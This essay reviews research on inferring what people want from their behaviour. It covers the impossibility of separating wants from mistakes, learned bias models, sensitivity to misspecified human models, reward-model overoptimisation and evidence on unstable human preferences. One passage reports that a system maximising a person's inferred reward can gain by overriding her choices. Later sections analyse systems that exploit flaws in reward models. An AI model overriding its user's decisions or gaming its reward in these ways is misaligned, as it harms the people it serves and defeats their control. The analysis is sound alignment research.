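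The critics' second objection is more serious. Armstrong and Mindermann give good reasons to think that the right explanation is complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. If the woman's brain really does store wants and make plans to satisfy them, the shortest program for her behaviour might well contain a reward function and a planner too. The greedy explanation would then have to contain that whole program plus its own addition, so it would be slightly longer than the right explanation. The paper doesn't rule this out, so the conjecture depends on how the brain works.

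Even if the critics are right about the brain, simplicity would give the right explanation only a narrow advantage. If the sign-flipped twin is five bits longer, the right explanation is 32 times as likely, which is not very reassuring when an assistant that adopted the twin would do the opposite of what the woman wants. A brain also seems unlikely to divide so neatly. The shortest program for her behaviour probably has many parts, including habits, cravings, plans and a wish to be polite. Somebody would have to decide which parts the assistant should serve and which it should compensate for.

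### Looking inside the head

The theorem concerns behaviour alone, so other kinds of evidence might still help tell wants apart from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. This is improbable, but he has been betting very confidently. She could fold, but she calls, which means both players show their cards.

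Suppose Alice calls Bob's bet in a poker hand. She may want money and have judged from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the tens he needs. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could see how Alice reached her decision could tell which explanation was right, because in the first she estimates her chances from the cards and in the second from Bob's manner.

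This works only if the reader knows which part of the procedure stands for the cards and which for Bob's manner. A programmer can label the variables, but brain activity has no labels, so a researcher has to make assumptions about what it represents. With a real Alice, it would be more natural to watch how she plays when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, but add that anyone who draws conclusions from her play already assumes a lot about people.

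Evidence from the brain would probably help explain the woman's grocery orders. If it showed that she compares how much she expects to enjoy each option, the indifferent explanation would look very poor. It might also show a strong craving at night and real regret at breakfast. But like any other evidence about her psychology, it wouldn't settle whether the craving or the regret was the mistake.

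### Assumptions that people share

People tell wants from mistakes all the time, and they often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they can't have learned from observing behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" because they concern what counts as acting reasonably. They regard their theorem as an instance of the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case don't imply what ought to be.

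A few such assumptions would settle most of the grocery example. If people roughly pursue what they want, the sign-flipped explanation is wrong. If their sincere statements are evidence of what they want, the sentence about sugar counts against the greedy explanation. If judgements made when rested count for more than those made when tired, the fourth explanation is the best one. These assumptions are simple, and Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of them would let a system infer the rest from data.

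A reader of *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives two examples that show how much inferences about wants depend on these assumptions. A man drinks coffee every morning, and a system infers that he would rather not but can't wake up without it. The same man has never taken heroin. If he tried it, he would probably behave as though he wanted it very much, so a system could infer that his abstinence is the mistake. Both inferences assume that something is keeping him from doing what he wants. Almost everyone accepts that the first might be right and rejects the second, but his behaviour so far doesn't explain why.

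People agree less in other cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, people disagreed over which answer to a puzzle about lotteries was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for the other answer. Even the order of questions in a survey can affect how people describe their values. A designer who wanted a system to adopt human judgements of rationality would have to choose whose judgements to use, and perhaps when to collect them.

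This is a serious difficulty for an assistant meant to manage someone's whole life, but less so for one that orders food. The designers could state their assumption in the settings and let the woman change it, for instance by choosing that what she says before noon overrides what she orders after nine. That setting is also a normative assumption, and a system with data only on her behaviour would have no basis for choosing it over its opposite.

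An assumption about what counts as a mistake can also give a system a reason to take over. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person isn't fully rational, a system that maximises her reward function can gain by overriding her choices. If the explanation is that she is weak at night, the assistant would score better by ignoring every order after nine than by carrying it out. They acknowledge that their framework has no place for self-determination, so if she cares about making her own decisions, somebody has to add that too.

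### Learning the biases from data

Researchers could train a neural network to learn people's mistakes instead of writing them down themselves. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried this with simulated agents that moved around small grids containing walls and seven squares with positive or negative rewards. Some agents planned perfectly. Others were short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them, or inclined to give in to a small reward on the way to a larger one. Each type also had a version that made random errors, for twelve agents in all.

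The program had to infer the rewards from the agents' behaviour. It represented the planner as a neural network, and Shah and colleagues assumed throughout that an agent plans in the same way in every grid. Because of the theorem they needed a further assumption, and they tried two:

1. *Some rewards are known.* The program saw 7,000 grids with both the rewards and the agent's behaviour, and used them to learn the planner. It then held the planner fixed and inferred the rewards in another 1,000 grids.
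2. *The agent is close to perfect.* The program first trained its planner to imitate simulated agents that made no mistakes. It then adjusted the planner and the rewards together until they fitted the real agent's behaviour in 8,000 grids.

To score the result, Shah and colleagues worked out the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured how much of the true reward it would collect. They compared this score with those of programs that used the same kind of network but assumed a fixed type of planner.

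| What the program assumed about the agent's planner | Share of the available reward, averaged over the twelve agents |
|---|---|
| It makes no mistakes | 67% |
| Its errors are random (Boltzmann rationality) | 80% |
| Unknown, but some of the rewards are known | 90% |
| Unknown, but close to perfect | 86% |
| Unknown, with no further assumption | 3% |

The last row illustrates the theorem. The program with no further assumption scored 2.6% whichever of the twelve agents it observed, which suggests that it attributed all the behaviour to the planner and learned nothing about the rewards, much like the indifferent explanation of the grocery orders. But when the researchers moved the walls and kept the rewards, it correctly predicted 72% of the moves of the agent that made no mistakes, compared with 64% for the program that started from perfect planning. The pattern was the same for the short-sighted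 and overconfident agents. An engineer who chose the program with the more accurate predictions would therefore have chosen the one whose inferred rewards were useless.

The other results are encouraging, because a vague assumption was enough to raise the score from 3% to 86%. Shah told Filan he had expected knowing some of the rewards to help much more than assuming that the agent is close to perfect, and was surprised by how small the difference was.

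But the neural network was a poor planner. For the agent that made no mistakes, an exact calculation recovered 98% of the reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards recovered 87%. The exact calculation also did better than the learning methods on agents with biases but no random errors, although it wrongly assumed these agents were unbiased. For the overconfident agent, for instance, it recovered 97%, and neither learning method got above 87%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from using a network was much larger than the gain from learning the biases.

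That conclusion seems a little too gloomy. Once the agents made random errors, the exact calculation often failed badly, and it averaged only 72% over all twelve. The task also favoured it, because the score depended mostly on finding the square with the highest reward, and an overconfident agent usually heads for that square even if it takes a foolish route. But the woman's mistake, if it is one, is where she ends up, so a program that assumed she was close to perfect would probably conclude that she wants the cake.

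The experiment involved no people, and it made the strong assumption that an agent always plans in the same way. A person may be careful with money but reckless with food. Shah told Filan that he couldn't define "the same way" formally, and that the program relied on neural networks tending to learn simple patterns. By then he was no longer convinced that the method would matter for aligning advanced AI. He expected an assistant to learn much more by reading, asking questions and checking its plans with people than by watching what they do.

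Later work has mostly taken more of the problem as given. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) gave their program the rewards and had it infer only the mistakes. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to notice or overlook ice, traffic cones and parked cars. The program estimated the strength of these tendencies from 125 drives per driver. It did well for traffic cones and worse for parked cars, because the penalty for hitting a parked car was so large that even drivers inclined to overlook them usually paid attention. If real people are similar, the biases that matter most may be the hardest to detect from ordinary behaviour. Banerjee and colleagues also applied the method to simulated drivers in scenes recorded from real traffic, but not to human drivers.

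*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) infers both what language models want and what mistakes they make. The models play a game over several rounds in which they can contribute something that benefits others. A low contribution might mean that a model gives little weight to others' outcomes, doesn't plan far enough ahead, or cares too little about later rounds. The method estimates all of these together, so uncertainty about one carries over into the others, which is better than picking one explanation and ignoring the rest. But the researchers still choose which faults to consider, and they don't include the possibility that a model wants to be generous but always does the opposite.

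When a program does know a person's biases, they can even help it work out what she wants. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a person has a reward on either side of her but risks falling into a hole if she goes for one. If she is rational, she stays away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so an observer can't tell which it is, but if she is too optimistic, she takes the risk and shows her preference by heading for that reward.

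The method that learns from known rewards could be tried on the grocery orders. Suppose the woman sometimes has a blood test in the morning and has been told to avoid sugar the night before. The assistant can fairly safely assume that she doesn't want cake on those evenings. If she orders it anyway, the assistant has evidence that her orders at night differ from what she wants, and could correct for this on other evenings too. But it would be assuming that she is weak in the same way every night, when she may simply want cake on evenings before a morning with no blood test.

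## How accurate a model of human behaviour has to be

Even if the designers of the grocery assistant have decided which of the woman's orders count as mistakes, they still have to describe how she comes to make them, and their description will be wrong in places. As a result, the assistant may misjudge what she wants, and it may then pursue that mistaken account so effectively that it makes her worse off.

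If a model of human behaviour leaves out even one ordinary fact about people, a program using it can infer an absurd goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who keeps forgetting her laptop passwords and having to reset them. A program that makes no allowance for forgetting might infer that she wants to keep resetting her passwords. It is harder to say whether a model that is nearly right can also lead to a conclusion that is badly wrong.

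### A tiny bias that ruins the inference

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved one discouraging and one encouraging theorem about how accurate a model of human behaviour has to be. They represent what a person wants as one or more numbers, called reward parameters. The program infers the parameter values that make the person's recorded actions most likely under its human model. The inference error is the squared distance between the inferred values and the true ones.

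The error in the human model is measured by its divergence from real behaviour. The divergence is zero if the model gives every action its true probability, and it grows as the model's probabilities move further from the true ones. If a commuter takes each of two roads half the time and the model assigns them probabilities of 57% and 43%, the divergence is about 0.01.

The discouraging theorem applies whenever actions vary continuously, as they do with a steering wheel. For any human model, any record of actions and any limit on the divergence, however small, there is a possible person who stays within that limit in every situation and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. Yet the squared error between that person's true parameters and the inferred ones is more than half the largest possible.

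Hong and colleagues give an example in which a person chooses a number between 0 and 1, such as the setting of a dial. She likes low settings if her reward parameter is near 0 and high ones if it is near 1. She turns the dial to 1, so a program that infers the parameter from her choice estimates that it is near 1. Her parameter is actually near 0, but she has a strange bias that multiplies the odds of her choosing a setting extremely close to 1 by a billion. That range of settings can be so narrow that she still almost never chooses one in it, and her overall behaviour barely differs from what the program's model predicts. The program's estimate is wrong because the one choice it was given happens to fall in that range.

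Hong and colleagues consider this case unlikely in practice because people don't form biases to fit the records that programs keep of them. The bias would have to affect exactly the recorded actions, which may be quite unrepresentative of what the person usually does. But the theorem means that a small divergence is not enough for a guarantee without a further assumption about how behaviour depends on what people want.

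### When a better human model guarantees a better inference

Hong and colleagues add the assumption of strong log-concavity. This means that a graph of the logarithm of an action's probability against the reward parameter must bend downwards everywhere, by at least some amount *c*, so it can have only one peak. Once raising the parameter starts to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. In their example, making chocolate more rewarding should never cause someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla to switch to vanilla.

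Under this assumption, the inference can't be much worse than the human model:

expected squared error ≤ (2 / c) × divergence

If *c* is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, which corresponds to an error of about 0.2 in the parameter. Halving the divergence halves this limit, so work on better human models is worthwhile.

With plenty of data, one can see why the bound holds:

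1. No human model can fit a person's behaviour better, on average, than a perfect description of it.
2. With the true parameters, the assumed model falls short of that perfect fit by exactly the divergence.
3. The inferred parameters fit at least as well as the true ones, because the program chose them for their fit. They can't do better than the perfect description either, so the two fits differ by no more than the divergence.
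4. Because the curve bends by at least *c*, parameters that fit almost equally well must be close together.

The bound is weaker than it looks for people who nearly always make the same choice, because their choices give little evidence of how strongly they prefer it. If someone chooses between two flavours by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the curvature is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that she picks chocolate. That is 0.25 when she is undecided but only about 0.01 when she picks chocolate 99% of the time. If the program has to consider parameters at which she would be that decisive, the limit in the example rises from 0.04 to about 2.

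Log-concavity can also fail in very simple situations. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up from the centre is the best move if the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. If a person goes up, a program can't determine from that move whether the parameter is low or high.

The bound is also hard to apply in practice because nobody can measure the divergence in it. That divergence compares the model with the person at her true parameters, which the program is trying to find. Engineers can only measure how well the model predicts her behaviour with the inferred parameters. As the example of the 99 days of boring work showed, a model can do well on that test and still be wrong about what she wants.

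Hong and colleagues therefore also bound the divergence itself for particular biases. One is short-sightedness, which they represent by a discount rate, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. For a program that assumes a rate of γ₁ and a person whose real rate is γ₂, the limit is

divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

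This limit is very loose. One of the paper's experiments had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a rate of 0.98. If the person's rate were 0.97, the formula would allow a divergence of up to 500, although the squared error in that experiment could never have exceeded 9. The experiments are better evidence than the formula of how much such a bias matters.

### Lava, a lunar lander and ten people

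In the first experiments, a simulated person crosses one of three small grids containing lava, a goal worth 3 points and a stopping place worth 1. On 30% of moves she goes in a direction she didn't choose. The program infers which of 64 values between 1 and 4 the goal has, assuming she is rational apart from random noise. Hong and colleagues gave her one of two biases, at various strengths. She either underestimates how often moves go astray, and so risks the lava to reach the goal, or is short-sighted and prefers the stopping place when it is closer. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value was small when the divergence was small.

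They found the same pattern in Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft on a pad. The program had to infer the pad's position, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 10,000 observed actions. Some simulated players misjudged the power of the engines, and others had not finished learning the game.

Hong and colleagues then collected games from 10 people. They generally failed to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways, especially when the pad was off-centre. The researchers trained a network to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the real human. The program began with a model of near-perfect play, and the researchers gradually mixed in more of the human network. The error in the pad's inferred position fell as the share of human play rose, and a small flaw in the model never caused a large error.

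This is encouraging, but the test was easy. The program had only one number to infer. The researchers also improved its human model by blending in the correct answer, which nobody has when modelling real people. A psychologist who corrects one bias in a model may leave another that it used to cancel out, so a more realistic model could give a worse inference. An error of 0.2 can also be serious, because a spacecraft that lands a fifth of the screen away has missed the pad.

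### Which flaws the standard human models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which flaws in the model of human behaviour still let the program reach the right answer, given unlimited data. They used two standards for a right answer. The lenient one requires the same behaviour to be best under both the inferred reward function and the true one, while the strict one requires both to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

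| What the program assumes about the person | It still finds the best behaviour if | It still ranks all behaviour correctly if |
|---|---|---|
| She always acts optimally | The assumption is exactly right | Never, even if the assumption is right |
| Boltzmann rationality | She takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Only the value of β is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy (she seeks reward but also varies her actions) | There is no simple condition | Only the weight on variety is wrong |

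The Boltzmann model is fairly robust. It tolerates any pattern of human error as long as the person still takes the best action in each situation more often than any other. That condition holds for a careless driver who usually turns the right way, but it fails for the kind of person an assistant most needs to understand, such as a woman who orders cake on most nights when she would be better off with salad.

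In all three models, a wrong discount rate can lead to a wrong reward function, and so can a wrong account of how the person's actions change her situation. Both mistakes are easy to make, because economists' estimates of how steeply people discount the future vary widely and people often misjudge what their actions will do. Skalse and Abate showed that even a nearly correct discount rate may not give a nearly correct reward function, contrary to what they had supposed in their previous paper, in 2023.

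Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. Two functions that rank all behaviour in the same order are at distance 0, two that rank it in opposite orders are at distance 1, and two unrelated ones are at about 0.5. They prove that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, nobody can guarantee that the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one is below 0.5. The same holds if the assumed effects of the person's actions are wrong in even one situation.

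For example, a woman might count tomorrow's rewards at 90% of today's and agree to help a friend move house. A program wrongly assumes 91% and looks for a reward function that explains her choice. In one candidate, helping earns her 1 point today and nothing tomorrow. In another, she loses 909 points today and gains 1,000 tomorrow. At 91%, the second also totals 910 − 909 = 1, so the two candidates explain her behaviour equally well. At her real rate of 90%, the second totals 900 − 909 = −9, and an assistant that relied on it would tell her to refuse. If the program's rate were closer to hers, larger numbers would produce the same disagreement.

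Wrong beliefs about the environment have a similar effect. In an example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a person steers right on a slippery floor and slides straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each a third of the time. One reward function gives her 3 points for going straight right and none for the diagonals. Another takes away 3 points for going straight right and gives her 3 for either diagonal. Both make steering right worth 1 point on average, so she would behave the same way under either. On a dry floor, where steering right always takes her straight right, the first function gives her 3 points and the second takes 3 away.

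Skalse and Abate also show that under the standard noisy models, even a tiny change in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. Suppose a man likes tea slightly more than coffee and chooses it 50.1% of the time. If a minor habit lowers this to 49.9%, the inferred preference switches to coffee. Excluding people with weak preferences doesn't remove the problem, because one can add large rewards that cancel each other out, as in the case of the friend moving house. These make the reward function look substantial, but the man's choices still depend on the tiny difference.

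### Why the verdicts differ

Both sets of theorems are about the same technique, but they make different assumptions about what a person might want. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the program chose one number from a short list. Skalse and Abate allow any reward function, including one in which helping a friend loses 909 points today and gains 1,000 tomorrow. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data are enough to identify one reward function, and Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases.

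They also measure error differently. Skalse and Abate note that squared distance can mislead in both directions. Doubling every reward produces a large distance without changing what the reward function recommends, while reversing the sign of some very small rewards changes every recommendation but produces only a small distance. The tea drinker is an example of the second case, because the program's error is negligible by squared distance but the largest possible by Skalse and Abate's measure. If the program only orders his drinks, squared distance is the more sensible measure, because he hardly cares which drink he gets. But the distance depends on the units chosen for the rewards, so a small number is not always reassuring.

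Finally, the encouraging theorem concerns the average error over the data a person might produce, while Skalse and Abate ask for a guarantee that covers every possible reward function, which a single contrived counterexample can defeat. They acknowledge this and suggest that considering only plausible reward functions might remove the worst cases. That restriction could also exclude the true reward function.

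For a narrow task, where engineers can list what a person might plausibly want, the experiments are a better guide than the worst case. The worst case involves two enormous rewards that almost cancel out, which is implausible for something like a customer's attitude to oat milk. The pessimistic results matter more for a system meant to learn what someone wants from life. People do make large sacrifices now for large benefits later, such as training for years to enter a career, and a small error about how they weigh the two can then change the system's conclusion about what they want.

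### Mistakes that reveal more than perfect choices

As the example of the optimist near the hole showed, a bias can help a program work out what someone wants, provided the program's model of that person includes the bias. In a driving experiment from *Human irrationality*, a simulated driver has one of four sets of preferences, which differ in how much she cares about speed. If she plans seven steps ahead, she merges between two other cars whichever set she has. If she plans only three steps ahead, she swerves off the road to overtake when she cares enough about speed, so her behaviour reveals something about her preferences. A program that was told how far ahead she planned typically gave her true preferences a probability of about 50% after observing the three-step driver, but 25% after observing the seven-step driver, which is no better than guessing among the four.

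Random errors can be informative too. A perfectly rational person takes chocolate every time, whether she likes it slightly more than vanilla or far more. Someone who follows the Boltzmann formula takes it 73% of the time if it is worth one point more and 95% of the time if it is worth three points more, so how often she takes vanilla shows how strong her preference is. The researchers tried eight kinds of irrationality in randomly generated environments. With enough data, seven of the eight revealed more about preferences than perfect rationality did, at some strength of the bias.

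The benefit depends on having the right human model. A program that treated a person's systematic bias as random noise could do worse than if it had ignored her behaviour and kept its initial guess. But the model didn't have to be exact. In many cases, a program whose model had the right kind of bias but the wrong strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality, and so did even a program that confused two kinds of short-sightedness.

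That seems to conflict with Skalse and Abate's proof that a slightly wrong discount rate removes any useful guarantee. The list of candidates probably explains the difference again. In the random environments, the program chose among 64 reward functions that placed rewards in only three situations, which left little room for large rewards that cancel out.

These people were all simulated because, as the paper explains, researchers can't score an inference about a real person without knowing her true reward function. They could learn that function only by making assumptions about her biases. Even the experiment with the ten Lunar Lander players worked only because the researchers had placed the landing pad themselves.

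### When a system acts on a flawed account of wants

An error in the inferred reward function does no harm until a system acts on it. Hong and colleagues deliberately measured only the error in the function's parameters, not how well a system would perform with them, because some environments magnify a small difference between two reward functions into a large one. Nobody can limit the damage without knowing where the system will be used.

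Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about programs whose model of human behaviour is exactly right. For the standard models, it does no harm that behaviour fits several reward functions, as long as the system uses what it has learned in the environment where it learned it, but there is no such guarantee in a new environment. For example, an exact model of how the person on the slippery floor behaves would still not show what she wanted on a dry one.

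Their measure of distance does give one guarantee about the harm. If a system switches from one way of behaving to another that it scores at least as highly, then

loss to the person ≤ U × (her best possible outcome − her worst possible outcome) × distance

where *U* is a constant that depends on the environment. The middle term is the range of outcomes that the system could bring about. A grocery assistant can make someone's week a little better or a little worse, so even a fairly inaccurate reward function can't do much harm. If a system manages her savings and medical care as well, the same distance permits a much larger loss.

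Models often leave out some of the things people care about. In 2020, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied a system whose reward function has this flaw. Optimising such a function can, under certain assumptions, lead to an outcome that is arbitrarily bad for the person, according to Skalse and Abate's summary of the result. When the included and omitted things compete for the same time, money or effort, the omitted ones get less of it.

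Suppose an assistant has 12 units of effort to divide among finding tasty food, keeping costs down and checking for allergens. The woman values each at the base-2 logarithm of the effort spent on it, so halving that effort lowers its value by one point. The assistant's reward function has the same form but leaves out allergens.

| Effort on taste | Effort on cost | Effort on allergens | Assistant's score | Worth to the woman |
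|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| 5.75 | 5.75 | 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| almost 6 | almost 6 | 0.001 | 5.2 | −4.8 |

The flawed reward function works well for her from the first row to the second, and anyone who tested the assistant at that stage would approve of it. After that, the function's score rises slowly while she loses more and more. In the last step, the score rises by about 0.1 and she loses nearly 9 points. A weaker optimiser with the same reward function would have stopped sooner and done less harm.

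Leaving something out is only one way this can happen. Skalse and Abate cite an earlier proof that if two reward functions rank behaviour differently, and neither treats all behaviour as equally good, then some change in behaviour raises the score on one and lowers it on the other. A flawed reward function therefore always makes this kind of failure possible, though the chance that the system finds it varies.

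### How hard the system searches

A chatbot's flawed account of what people want is usually its reward model. Suppose a reward model is accurate for 999 responses in 1,000 but scores the remaining one so highly that it beats any good answer. The reward model would be 99.9% accurate on a test of ordinary responses. If the system writes 10 responses and sends the one with the highest score, the chance that it sends a bad one is about 1%. If it writes 1,000, the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is close to certain. The reward model is equally accurate in all three cases, but a system that writes more responses is more likely to produce one that the reward model badly overrates.

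Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every response would have been too expensive, so one large reward model stood in for human judgement. They used its ratings to train other reward models, optimised a language model against these, and checked how the stand-in scored the results. The stand-in's score first rose and then fell, while the score on the trained model went on rising. When the system picked the best of many responses, the stand-in's score roughly followed the curve

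score = d × (α − βd)

Here *d* measures how far the system has moved from its original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at *d* = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the gain is zero. Larger reward models and more training data made the decline less severe. The stand-in for people was also a reward model, so the experiment shows how one model's scores come to differ from another's, and real people might respond differently.

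*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) analyses the same problem theoretically. It proves that a low enough average error in a learned reward function guarantees low regret, but how low the error has to be depends on the data. For any fixed level of error, there are realistic datasets on which a reward function can stay within that level and still lead the system to behave badly. Mistakes about behaviour that is rare in the data add little to the average error, but optimisation can make that behaviour common. The paper finds that similar problems remain when engineers penalise the system for moving away from its original behaviour, as they often do when training chatbots.

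How accurately a system has to model people depends on how hard it optimises and how far it moves from familiar situations. A crude model may be good enough for a grocery assistant that picks the best of ten baskets, all similar to ones a shopper has bought before. If the assistant searches through ten thousand diets she has never tried, the same model could well lead it to choose one that looks good only because the model is wrong about her.

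Designers can make up for a poor human model by limiting the system's search, by keeping the system close to behaviour people have already judged, or by having it ask when it is uncertain. These limits also rule out improvements. An assistant that stays close to the woman's past orders won't put her on a dangerous diet, but it will keep sending her cake.

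## Whether people have stable preferences to find

The researchers knew where the Lunar Lander players wanted to land, but nobody knows in advance whether the woman with the grocery app wants cake or fruit. She may already rank one above the other before she opens the app, or she may have no ranking until she has to choose.

Many psychologists think people often construct their preferences when asked about them. On this view, people do care about things, but a person often works out how particular options compare while she is answering the question, so a different question can produce a different ranking. If this is right, an assistant that collects more of her answers won't necessarily get closer to what she wants, because there may be no earlier ranking for the answers to reveal.

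### Two bets that no ranking fits

The best-known evidence comes from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked people to choose between pairs of bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair was likely to win a modest amount, and the other offered a smaller chance of a large amount. A transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic gives one student's answers:

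| Bet | If he wins | If he loses | Prices he asked, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35 chances in 36 of gaining 400 points | 1 chance in 36 of losing 100 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Long shot | 11 chances in 36 of gaining 1,600 points | 25 chances in 36 of losing 150 | 500, 650, 550 |

He also chose between the two bets three times and took the safe bet each time. The price of a bet is the smallest amount for which he would sell the right to play it. His final prices were 550 points for the long shot and 400 for the safe bet, so he should prefer the long shot. A reward function would have to rate the safe bet higher to explain his choices and lower to explain his prices. When Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, he said he was.

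He could lose points by acting on answers like these. Suppose he holds the safe bet and trades at the values he stated. He sells it for 400 points, buys the long shot for 550, and then swaps the long shot for the safe bet, which he prefers. He now has the bet he started with and 150 fewer points.

In the largest of their 1971 experiments, 173 students considered imaginary bets. In 42.5% of cases they chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot, and in only 3% did they do the opposite. Indifference is an unlikely explanation, because the students reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them. Another 14 students played for real money, answered everything three times and heard their earlier answers before giving the final ones. They still chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 32% of cases, and did the opposite in 5%.

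According to Lichtenstein and Slovic, preference reversals happen because people who price a bet start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, while people choosing between two bets have no such starting point. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, the size of the possible win affected only people's prices, and the size of the possible loss affected only their choices. The eye-tracking study *Attentional shifts and preference reversals* adds evidence that where people direct their attention contributes to the reversals.

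### How settled the choices are

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, replicated preference reversals in Las Vegas. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott expected the reversals to disappear, or at least shrink, under stronger incentives and stricter controls, but when they tested this in 1979, the reversals persisted.

Preference reversals are weaker evidence against settled preferences than they look, though. Loomes and Pogrebna (2015), in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, asked whether people contradict themselves when they only make choices. They offered 184 people an 80% chance of £12, a 25% chance of £50, or various amounts of money for certain. Such choices can show how much someone values a bet without asking her for a price. If she usually takes the bet over £6 but usually takes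 £8 over the bet, she values it at about £7.

They used eight amounts and repeated each choice four times because random variation can look like a systematic contradiction. Suppose a woman picks each bet half the time and values both at the same amount on average, but is less sure about the long shot. Offered slightly more than that amount, she takes the long shot instead 27% of the time and the safe bet instead only 7% of the time. The chance that her choices go round in a circle is then:

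- Long shot over money, money over safe bet, safe bet over long shot: 0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5 = 12.6%
- Safe bet over money, money over long shot, long shot over safe bet: 0.07 × 0.73 × 0.5 = 2.6%

A hundred people like her would produce five times as many circles in one direction as in the other, although none of them has a real contradiction in her preferences.

When values were inferred from repeated choices, only 13 of the 184 people reversed. When the same people stated the value of each bet directly, by moving a slider, 117 reversed in the usual direction and one in the opposite direction. Eighty-five of them valued the long shot at more than £12, the most the safe bet could pay, and still chose the safe bet all eight times.

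Most people's choices fitted a single ranking fairly well, apart from some randomness, but asking people to state values gave a very different result. This supports using the Boltzmann model, which assumes this kind of randomness, as long as a system learns only from choices. It doesn't show that choices reveal what people really want, and Loomes and Pogrebna decline to claim that they do. People might give too much weight to the chance of winning when they choose, just as they give too much weight to the prize when they set a price.

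### Whether experience uncovers a preference

In 1996, Plott argued that people do have stable preferences but need practice to discover them. He thought people act on impulse when a task is unfamiliar, then become more consistent as they learn the consequences of their decisions. An experiment published the same year by James Cox and Grether supports this view. When people priced bets in repeated auctions, with money at stake and immediate feedback, the usual preference reversals had largely disappeared after five rounds.

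Repetition alone doesn't seem to be enough to make people consistent. Loomes and Pogrebna's participants valued each bet four times, in between many choices about the same bets, and still contradicted themselves, but they received no feedback. Feedback, however, may create the preference it seems to uncover. Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden found in 2003 that people in repeated auctions moved their bids towards the prices they had seen. Someone who has learned the going rate for a bet will price it consistently, whatever they thought of it beforehand.

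People sometimes regard their own inconsistencies as mistakes, which gives some support to Plott. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck (2022) found that participants were usually willing to adopt standard rules of consistent choice, and that many changed their choices when shown that they had broken one. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the data and found that this held for only two of the six rules. The first is that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, she should prefer A to C. The second is that adding an option she doesn't want shouldn't change her choice among the rest. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule, with smaller effects.

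But a person can become consistent without discovering anything. The student with the two bets could lower his price for the long shot, or he could start choosing it. Either change would give him a coherent ranking, and the two rankings would be opposites.

The woman with the grocery app is harder to explain with Plott's account. She has had plenty of feedback from eating cake and from how she felt the next morning, but her orders still conflict with what she says. The account works better for choices whose results are quick and clear than for ones where a person learns the lesson but doesn't act on it. It also doesn't help much with decisions such as whether to have children, which few people can practise.

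### Defending a choice one did not make

In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After each choice, they handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons, but three times they used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, participants did not report 87% of these swaps at the time. Some people justified their supposed choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

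An assistant might ask a person for her reasons to tell whether a preference is considered or a whim. In choice blindness, people don't notice that their choice has been swapped and give reasons for an option they didn't pick, which suggests that fluent reasons are poor evidence of a considered preference. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* reports that comparisons of people's explanations found no significant difference, for instance in certainty or emotion, between real choices and swapped ones. This is also a problem for interview methods such as Moral Graph Elicitation, which rely on what people say they would pay attention to.

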